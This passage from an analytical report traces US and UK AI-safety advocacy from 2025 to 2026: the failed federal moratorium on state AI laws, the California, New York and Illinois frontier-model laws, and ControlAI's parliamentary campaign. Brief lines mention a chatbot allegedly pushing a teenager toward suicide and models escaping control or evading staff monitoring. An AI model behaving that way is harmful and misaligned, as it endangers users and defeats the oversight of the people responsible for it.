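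The dispute over money gave opponents an argument unrelated to AI. Obsolete calculated that Montana's expected BEAD funding equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. The threat to funding was therefore greatest in rural states, many of which had Republican senators. Cruz had added the funding condition to satisfy the parliamentarian, but it made the ban harder to defend within his own party.

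### Small groups, governors and populists

On 19 May, Demand Progress, a non-profit that works on technology policy, organised an early protest letter to House leaders with more than 140 other organisations (Demand Progress, *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, 2025). Two days later, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) helped lead another letter, from 77 groups. Its partners included the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025), which published the letter. The House passed the bill the next day. The groups had had eleven days to respond since the text was released, and few House members were paying attention. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said on 3 June that she hadn't known it contained the ban, and promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban.

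The groups had more time in the Senate. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published on 6 June, took state laws from five policy areas and assessed whether the ban would void each one. The paper was the kind of free staff work that Hall and Deardorff describe, and it let a senator's office discuss laws on children's safety or government use of AI without discussing catastrophic risk. More than 50 civil rights organisations wrote to senators the following week.

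Other opponents had more political weight. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a letter opposing the ban from 17 Republican governors. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. CalMatters (2025) lists the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote in opposition, including Megan Garcia, who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

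These opponents had different reasons. The governors wanted to protect state powers, unions worried about jobs, and some religious conservatives thought trying to build superhuman minds was blasphemous. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Texas state senator Angela Paxton explains that the ban would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Because so many Republican officials objected, a Republican senator could oppose the ban on states' rights grounds and still support the president's bill.

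The industry was divided too. American Edge, a group funded largely by Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements for the ban. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the largest companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. The safety groups had at least one rich company on their side, Anthropic, which lobbied against the ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*.

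### From the compromise to the vote

By late June, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had asked their leader to remove the ban. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, they would have 50 votes, one short of what they needed, because an amendment fails on a tie.

Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want Congress to override it. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban that exempted such laws.

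LawAI published a response at 9:55 that evening. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the new text protected these laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save, deals almost entirely with AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court would therefore probably find that the exemption did not cover it. Even if a court decided otherwise, companies could spend years contesting the point.

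R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it only added examples to an existing exemption for general laws. That reading was possible, but it offered little reassurance to a senator who wanted certainty.

On Monday, Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance led a letter from more than 130 organisations that made the same argument about the ELVIS Act. ARI called the clause a "loophole" in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media objected that the senators had written their child-safety language without consulting it.

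Two populist conservatives were trying to sway Blackburn at the same time, as Nguyen recounts in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a lawyer with White House contacts, called the broadcaster Steve Bannon at about 8 a.m. and told him the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon spent the first hour of his show on it, then spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she withdrew. Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president from endorsing the deal.

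Blackburn withdrew at about 8 p.m. An hour later, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, which gave the opponents a likely 51st vote. Supporters of the ban hoped for a statement from Trump, but none came. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

### Why 99 to 1 is misleading

Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, as did many Republicans who would have voted to keep it a day earlier. Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Republican leaders sought a unanimous vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill and to signal that the total did not reflect senators' actual opinions. The one senator who voted to keep the ban, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had not been much involved in the dispute.

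Chilson supported the ban, so he had a reason to describe the defeat as narrow, but senators' public positions fit his account. Opponents had about 51 votes when Collins joined them. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. More Republicans may have been ready to defect by midnight, as Davis claimed at the time, but nobody knows how many because the leaders gave up before a contested vote.

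### How much credit the safety groups deserve

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the ban's defeat. Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's lobbyist, said events had gone "basically" as the two men described. His account is more believable because it credits people outside his organisation, though a lobbyist also gains by flattering powerful allies. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

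The written record supports giving the safety groups more credit than that account does. LawAI identified the flaw the night before Bannon's broadcast, and Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups passed its analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Blackburn explained herself on Tuesday by saying there were "problems with the language". The order of events is consistent with LawAI having influenced her but doesn't prove that it did, because her own staff could have found the same flaw, and Davis may have reached his view of the compromise independently.

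The Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the defeat to serious drafting flaws and procedural problems. Advocates could still have contributed, since somebody had to find the flaws and explain them to senators within a day. Procedure alone did not stop the ban, because the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, allowed it.

Without the safety groups, the ban would still have faced opposition from the governors, the child-safety campaigners and Bannon's audience, and Greene's threat could have caused trouble in the House. It might well have failed anyway. But the Senate margin was so small that any of several contributions could have been decisive, and the five-year version would have had a better chance of surviving without the groups. They deserve a substantial share of the credit for organising opponents and explaining the text. They had much less to do with Republican senators'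 distrust of technology companies, which made the arguments against the ban persuasive.

The vote is also weak evidence of support for laws against catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, who worries about such risks, noticed that hardly anyone mentioned them. Transformer guessed that the Senate would have passed a ban limited to laws like SB 1047. Nobody can check that, but it is plausible, because Blackburn for one day accepted a deal that would have stopped states from regulating the most dangerous models for five years, as long as it protected children and musicians.

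### The second attempt and the test of blocking

The Carnegie Endowment thought in July that the split among Republicans could deter Congress from trying again soon. Less than five months later, on 17 November, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were seeking to put a ban into the defence bill (NDAA), which Congress passes every year and often uses for unrelated measures. Trump, who had stayed silent in July, now publicly told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

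The opponents responded faster this time. Two days after Scalise spoke, more than 250 organisations sent Congress a letter coordinated by Demand Progress, according to the group's *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Hawley, Paul, Bannon and several Republican governors still opposed the ban, and Congress again did not enact it. The groups could reuse the alliances and arguments they had built in the summer, although opposition from Republican governors and senators probably mattered more.

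Both episodes support the prediction that small groups can block legislation more easily than they can get it passed. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress could both oppose the ban without agreeing on what a good AI law would require. Passing a law would have required that agreement, and Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. A year earlier, some of the same groups had helped get SB 1047 through both chambers of California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

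But the case is not a clean test of what poor groups can do. On their own they failed to stop the ban in the House, where they had little time and few Republican allies. They succeeded in the Senate on a side that included 17 governors and a broadcaster who could reach Blackburn by telephone. Blocking legislation is ordinarily easier than passing it, but less so here because the ban was in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass. The result fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies in government matter more than a group's own budget.

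### Executive Order 14365

The Trump administration had been preparing another way to restrict state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, published three weeks after the Senate vote, proposed withholding broadband funds from states with "burdensome" AI laws, and a draft executive order was circulating by the time Scalise revived the ban. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose any federal broadband (BEAD) money they did not need for building networks.

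The order is weaker than the ban because a president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. The task force has to persuade a court that a particular law is invalid, and the state can enforce the law until then. But the order can have an effect without a court victory, because a state may change a law to avoid a long lawsuit or the loss of funds.

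Small groups also had fewer ways to stop the order. In the Senate, they had needed to help win over one or two Republicans, who voted publicly and answered to voters in their states. The order needed only Trump's signature, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had supported the original ban. Davis could text the president, but most safety groups had no comparable access. Groups like EPIC could publish objections and respond when agencies asked for comments. They did so in July 2026, after the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

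In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the decision to replace the original law, but the timing alone is not enough to tell by how much.

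## 2025 and 2026: the state laws of California, New York and Illinois

Less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, three states had laws on catastrophic risk from AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Each law requires the largest frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. SB 1047 would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but none of the three laws does.

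### A report from the governor's own experts

The experts Newsom named on the day of the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" policy under which companies would disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

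In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules based on empirical evidence. According to *SB 53* (2025), a summary written by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses for the bill's final vote, the report found "unclear but growing evidence" that AI could assist hacking or biological attacks or escape human control. The report also argued that mandatory incident reporting would produce more evidence. Wiener could now cite the governor's own advisers in response to his objection.

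Li's involvement also helped, because opponents of SB 1047 had relied on her article against the bill and could not easily dismiss a report she had led as the work of alarmists.

Newsom would have had little reason to appoint the experts if no bill had reached his desk. The groups that sponsored SB 1047 failed to get it enacted, but they indirectly brought about an official inquiry into its subject.

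### Fitting the bill to the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster CalCompute. The Senate passed that version on 28 May by 37 votes to 0. In July, a few weeks after the report appeared, Wiener added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly amended the text again on 5 September.

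Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety legislation, took the place of the CAIS Action Fund. Together with other groups, it sent lawmakers a letter matching the bill to the report's recommendations:

- The report called for transparency about risks and the measures against them, and the bill required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.
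- The report wanted the public to know how developers test models before release, and the bill required them to publish the results of their risk assessments.
- The report recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and the bill provided for both.
- The report suggested protecting employees who reveal dangers that break no existing law, and the bill protected reports of catastrophic risk as well as reports of violations.

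The letter is an unusually clear record of what Kingdon called coupling. The sponsors attached their existing proposals to a report the governor had commissioned. Wiener's framework of September 2023 had included disclosure of safety tests, and SB 1047 had included incident reports and whistleblower protection. The report therefore served more as a justification for the sponsors' proposals than as a source of new ideas.

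The report recommended having third parties check companies' safety work, as MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Wiener's summer version of SB 53 would eventually have required such audits, but lawmakers cut the requirement from the final bill in September.

They also removed a provision, praised in the sponsors' letter, that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. This is a substantial loss because a computing threshold can become outdated within a few years.

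### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by a preliminary count of 45 votes to 7, according to the staff analysis. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The votes give little evidence that advocates won over many legislators between the two sessions. The Senate's final vote was almost the same as on SB 1047, which had passed 29 to 9. Opposition in the Assembly fell from 15 votes to about 7, perhaps only because the bill was weaker. The outcome changed because Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed the later bill. Wiener had removed much of what Newsom had objected to.

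Opposition also grew while the bill was pending, as it had in 2024. In May, no senator voted against the version that covered whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but eight opposed the bill once it included duties for developers.

The staff analysis lists 48 supporting organisations, including the state labour federation, the California Democratic Party and many AI safety groups. The eight opponents it lists are all business associations, among them TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments and four days before the Assembly voted.

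Newsom had vetoed the law's predecessor, but in his signing statement he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### New York passes a stricter bill

New York's legislature had already passed a bill by then. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes the bill as inspired by SB 1047. In a memo, Bores said AI laboratories should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose serious incidents.

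Both chambers passed an amended version on 12 June. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the safety plan and the incident reports. It also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

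The RAISE bill addressed CalChamber's objection to SB 1047 about liability for what strangers do with a model. Harm caused by another person would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Courts would still have faced hard cases, but a company with sensible safeguards would not have been liable for every misuse.

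A second clause closed a gap in the computing threshold. In "knowledge distillation", a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which can cost far less than training a large one. The bill covered such a model if training it cost more than $5 million in computing power.

### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature changes it the following year. These changes, called chapter amendments, give the governor more control over the text than simply signing or vetoing the bill would. They also move the final bargaining out of public view, where research on lobbying suggests that company resources matter most.

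Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time she had to act on New York's RAISE Act. She first proposed rewriting it completely, and neither side would compromise at first, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders eventually got some stronger provisions restored, and she signed the bill in December, about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Both chambers had passed the agreed amendments by 11 March 2026, and she signed them on 27 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026), which cites the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

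Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (New York Law Journal, 2025). This was true of the release ban, which depended on a court's view of what risk was unreasonable. But the agreement mostly replaced the ban with California's disclosure rules instead of making it more precise.

New York's maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Developers no longer had to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and secured a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

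Advocates had tried to protect the stronger text. In November, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) co-signed a coalition letter that compared the bill to the protections governments had failed to adopt when social media was new. The comparison let legislators see inaction on AI as repeating a past mistake, without judging technical claims about future models. But the groups had no vote in the negotiations between Hochul and the legislature.

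### What happened to the audit clause

Accounts of the RAISE Act often misstate the history of its audit requirement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that the signed act required an annual independent audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

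The text that both chambers passed in June contains no audit requirement. Legislators had already removed it, along with the protection for employees, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, which mentions concerns about the audits' cost and effectiveness. Companies may well have encouraged the change, but it was made before Hochul's negotiations.

California's legislature passed an audit requirement in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Lawmakers in California and New York then each dropped audits from a later bill before passing it. By the end of 2025, audit requirements had failed three times, each at a different stage. Still, the advocacy groups had made the idea familiar enough that Illinois legislators didn't have to invent it.

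### Illinois acts in sixteen days

In February 2026, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill was a version of California's law and even included a public computing cluster, called ILCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers and also dealt with chatbots and children.

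In May Edly-Allen put the proposal into SB 315, a placeholder bill that had been idle for over a year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which copies the legislature's record, shows how quickly it moved:

- On 11 May she filed the first of four amendments.
- On 13 May and 20 May the Senate's executive committee approved the first two, each time by 13 to 0.
- On 21 May the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill by 52 to 5.
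- On 26 May a House committee approved it by 12 to 0.
- On 27 May the House passed it by 110 to 0.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. At the signing, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald.

Sixteen days is very fast for a technical law, and was possible because California and New York had already supplied the definitions. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm would have to come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts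 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls this definition virtually identical to those in the other two states.

Edly-Allen also used the advocates' comparison with social media, telling a committee that lawmakers could not approach AI the same way. ILCompute was dropped in the move to SB 315, and the unanimous House vote suggests that supporters didn't need it to broaden their coalition.

### The companies and the audit

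OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic later said it had been the first laboratory to support the bill. OpenAI's support was more surprising. In *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, MultiState describes a key participant's "sudden change of heart" and reports that OpenAI now backed the three states' common framework as a route to a national standard, an approach the company called "reverse federalism".

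Trade associations still opposed the audit requirement. TechNet's representative told the committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has some merit, because financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure an AI model's safety. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

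Didech replied that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. Lawmakers also delayed the audits until 2028 and added rules about auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets. Capitol News Illinois attributes those later amendments to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, the Secure AI Project (which it calls Secure AI) and Anthropic, a company that the safety group wanted to regulate.

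As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to the relevant unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state.

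The auditor mainly checks whether the company has kept its own promises. If the company commits in its safety framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can look for records of those tests. If the company writes only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has little to check. The NYU Stern Center makes this point and considers the audit modest but useful.

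The researcher Josephine Schwab, who wrote about New York's lack of audits in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, thinks this kind of check is not enough. She also wants outsiders to repeat companies' capability tests, try to defeat their safeguards and judge whether the framework itself is adequate. She warns that fining companies for breaking their own commitments encourages them to be cautious about what they commit to. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor also has influence over the findings, since the auditor will want to be hired again.

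Illinois addressed one of Schwab's concerns by requiring that the state receive the report. Her main concern remains, because no official has to decide whether a company's framework is good enough. Still, published audits would make it easier to compare vague frameworks with detailed ones, and legislators could later use those comparisons to argue for minimum standards.

### What the groups gained and gave up

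The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the three laws, and includes the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, California | RAISE, as passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended 2026 | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A computing threshold and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; some distilled models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
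| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care against critical harm | For missing or false disclosures, or breaking its own framework | For releasing a model with unreasonable risk, among other violations | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus failure to obtain an audit |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
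| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if they work on safety risks | No provision | No provision | Protected if they work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. For a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in more than that in a day. But SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas California can now fine a company for failing to publish a required document.

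Companies also gained from the definition of an incident. Under the Illinois law, which follows California's on this point, theft of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. If a hostile government stole a model but had not yet used it, the theft alone would not have to be reported. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered such a theft if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Few people outside the negotiations would have noticed the difference, which fits the prediction that companies do best on obscure details.

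The groups also made some gains. SB 53 and SB 315 require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A dangerous model can cause harm before its public release, for example if staff use it for research and it evades their monitoring. SB 315 also requires developers to publish a justification for any material change to their safety frameworks, though they can still weaken their commitments.

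The laws also avoid some of the strongest objections to SB 1047. Companies that only use or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A startup therefore has no compliance costs of its own for using such a model. The laws contain no general duty to prevent misuse, so an open-source developer has less reason to fear that publishing a model will itself break the law.

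### What each side asked for

The safety groups had asked for a duty of care, outside audits, incident reports and protection for employees. They obtained incident reports in all three states, employee protection in two, audits in one, and a duty of care in none.

In August 2025 OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had joined the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. California did not accept the EU code as a substitute, but all three states let developers comply through equivalent federal standards. Illinois required that any such standard also include audits. Trade associations wanted no audit clause, but Illinois included one.

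Anthropic came closest to getting what it wanted. In July 2025 it published a proposal for a transparency law that would cover only the largest developers, require them to publish safety frameworks, and prohibit false statements about their compliance with those frameworks. The final SB 53 has all three features. Wiener had proposed disclosure of safety tests two years earlier, so Anthropic did not originate the main idea. Anthropic may have influenced the details, and its endorsement made it harder for other companies to claim that the law was unworkable.

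California also considered two bills that approached audits differently. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, with support from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI. An early version would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

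Laboratories have an obvious reason to back SB 813, because they already pay for outside tests of their models and certification would give them legal protection in return. But certifying organisations might compete for clients by being lenient, and injured people might find it harder to win in court. SB 315 requires audits without offering legal protection, and states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. AB 1405 is easier to reconcile with the Illinois approach than SB 813 is, because its register and common rules would partly address TechNet's complaint about the lack of standards.

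### Persistence or company consent

Supporters of the laws can attribute their passage to persistence and to having bill text already written. Wiener worked on AI safety legislation for two years before the governor signed a bill, and two of SB 1047's sponsors kept working with him after it was vetoed. Bores adapted SB 1047 before California had passed a replacement. Hochul then used California's new law as her model, and Illinois followed both states. The pattern fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

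Critics argue that the bills became law because they no longer threatened the companies. The Secure AI Project told legislators that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That was a sensible way to win votes, but it concedes much of the critics' argument. Turning voluntary promises into legal duties still has value, since a company can otherwise abandon a promise when competition makes it harder to keep, but it does little to make the companies safer than they had already agreed to be.

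Company support seems to have mattered more to governors than to legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 although most of the industry opposed it, but Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed the stricter RAISE Act by large margins, and Hochul rewrote it. At least one leading laboratory publicly supported each of the two bills that governors signed without demanding a rewrite, SB 53 and SB 315. But one company's support was not enough to secure a signature, since Anthropic had cautiously supported the final version of SB 1047.

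Four bills are too few to separate the effect of company consent from that of other causes. Newsom had promised to work on new legislation when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 followed the advice of his own experts. Pritzker had large majorities from both parties behind the Illinois bill. Governors may also have independently preferred moderate bills for the same reasons companies did.

The groups' persistence may be part of the reason OpenAI supported the Illinois law. Once California and New York had enacted similar laws, OpenAI had to meet most of the Illinois requirements anyway. It had little to gain by opposing a third law, and supporting the law helped its case for one national standard. OpenAI changed its position after the groups and their legislative allies had won in both states, so the change cannot explain those earlier laws.

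The three laws therefore only partly contradict the prediction that small groups block legislation more easily than they pass it. The groups got laws passed, but not strong laws that the whole industry opposed. Without the groups, California would probably have had no SB 1047, no working group in September 2024 and no frontier law a year later, while New York and Illinois might eventually have copied a federal or European transparency rule. The groups' persistence mattered most for the Illinois audit clause, because they had kept asking for outside checks after other states removed them, although the support of two leading companies made the clause much easier to keep.

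## 2024 to 2026: ControlAI's briefings and the campaign to ban superintelligence

In the American states, safety groups got laws passed by settling for rules that at least one leading company could accept. ControlAI, a British non-profit, went much further and asked governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The group's briefings of British politicians led to more than a hundred public endorsements, an amendment proposing an AI "kill switch" and a bill to ban superintelligence. By the end of November 2026, neither the amendment nor the bill had become law.

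Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025). ControlAI could therefore ask Labour politicians to support something their own party had promised.

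### How the briefings worked

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. The group drafts policies against superintelligence, explains the danger to everyone with a part in making the law, and asks each of them to take a public position. A writer who posts as lgonza, with a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the parliamentary part as a funnel. It has five steps:

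1. An adviser writes to a parliamentarian whom the group has never met and asks for a meeting.
2. At the meeting, online or in person, the adviser explains why many AI researchers fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
3. The adviser asks the politician to sign a short statement.
4. The politician's support becomes public, through ControlAI's list of names and sometimes through interviews or speeches.
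5. Supporters ask questions, secure debates, and table amendments or bills, some of which ControlAI helps to draft.

An MP who has just heard from a stranger that AI could cause human extinction is unlikely to sponsor a bill, but may sign a statement that former ministers have already signed. Each public signature makes the next politician less afraid of looking foolish. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" in the statement, even though MPs and staffers who saw an early draft had said nobody would sign anything containing it.

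The text opens by paraphrasing the 2023 CAIS statement on extinction. Signatories then praise specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, and agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government for the binding regulation it promised, but not for a ban. At this stage ControlAI was mainly a problem broker, in Knaggård's terms. It became a policy entrepreneur once it had a draft law to offer.

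### The campaign's figures

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had between nine and fifteen full-time employees over the period, and about three of them worked on the British parliamentary campaign. They had held more than 160 meetings. lgonza and a co-author report that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting.

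Anyone can check the list of signatories, but the conversion rate comes from ControlAI's own records. The rate excludes everyone who ignored the first email, and people who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who don't. It also can't account for every signature. Even if all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come from politicians who signed by email, signed before their meeting began or already agreed with the group.

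The public played a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures.

Even if the conversion rate is somewhat inflated, it is a problem for Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying, because many of these politicians had apparently taken no position before someone explained the issue to them. Some may have been sympathetic without saying so, but a campaign that started with no parliamentary contacts could hardly have grown this large without persuading people.

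### Testing the claim of unusual efficiency

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British political history. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of its staff as founders and members. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They published the work openly and invited criticism, and their figures are detailed enough for readers to repeat the comparison.

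They chose eight other campaigns. The closest in design is Zero Hour, a small organisation that has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. Dividing signatures by months and by parliamentary staff gives a rate per staff-month, or the number of signatures for each month that one person worked:

ControlAI: 125 ÷ (16 × 3) = 2.6

Zero Hour, with one member of staff: 246 ÷ (66 × 1) = 3.7

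Zero Hour, with two: 246 ÷ (66 × 2) = 1.9

The table shows the same calculation for two more campaigns. The People's Pledge sought a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought a law on climate change.

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Parliamentary staff | Per month | Per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
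| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | about 3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
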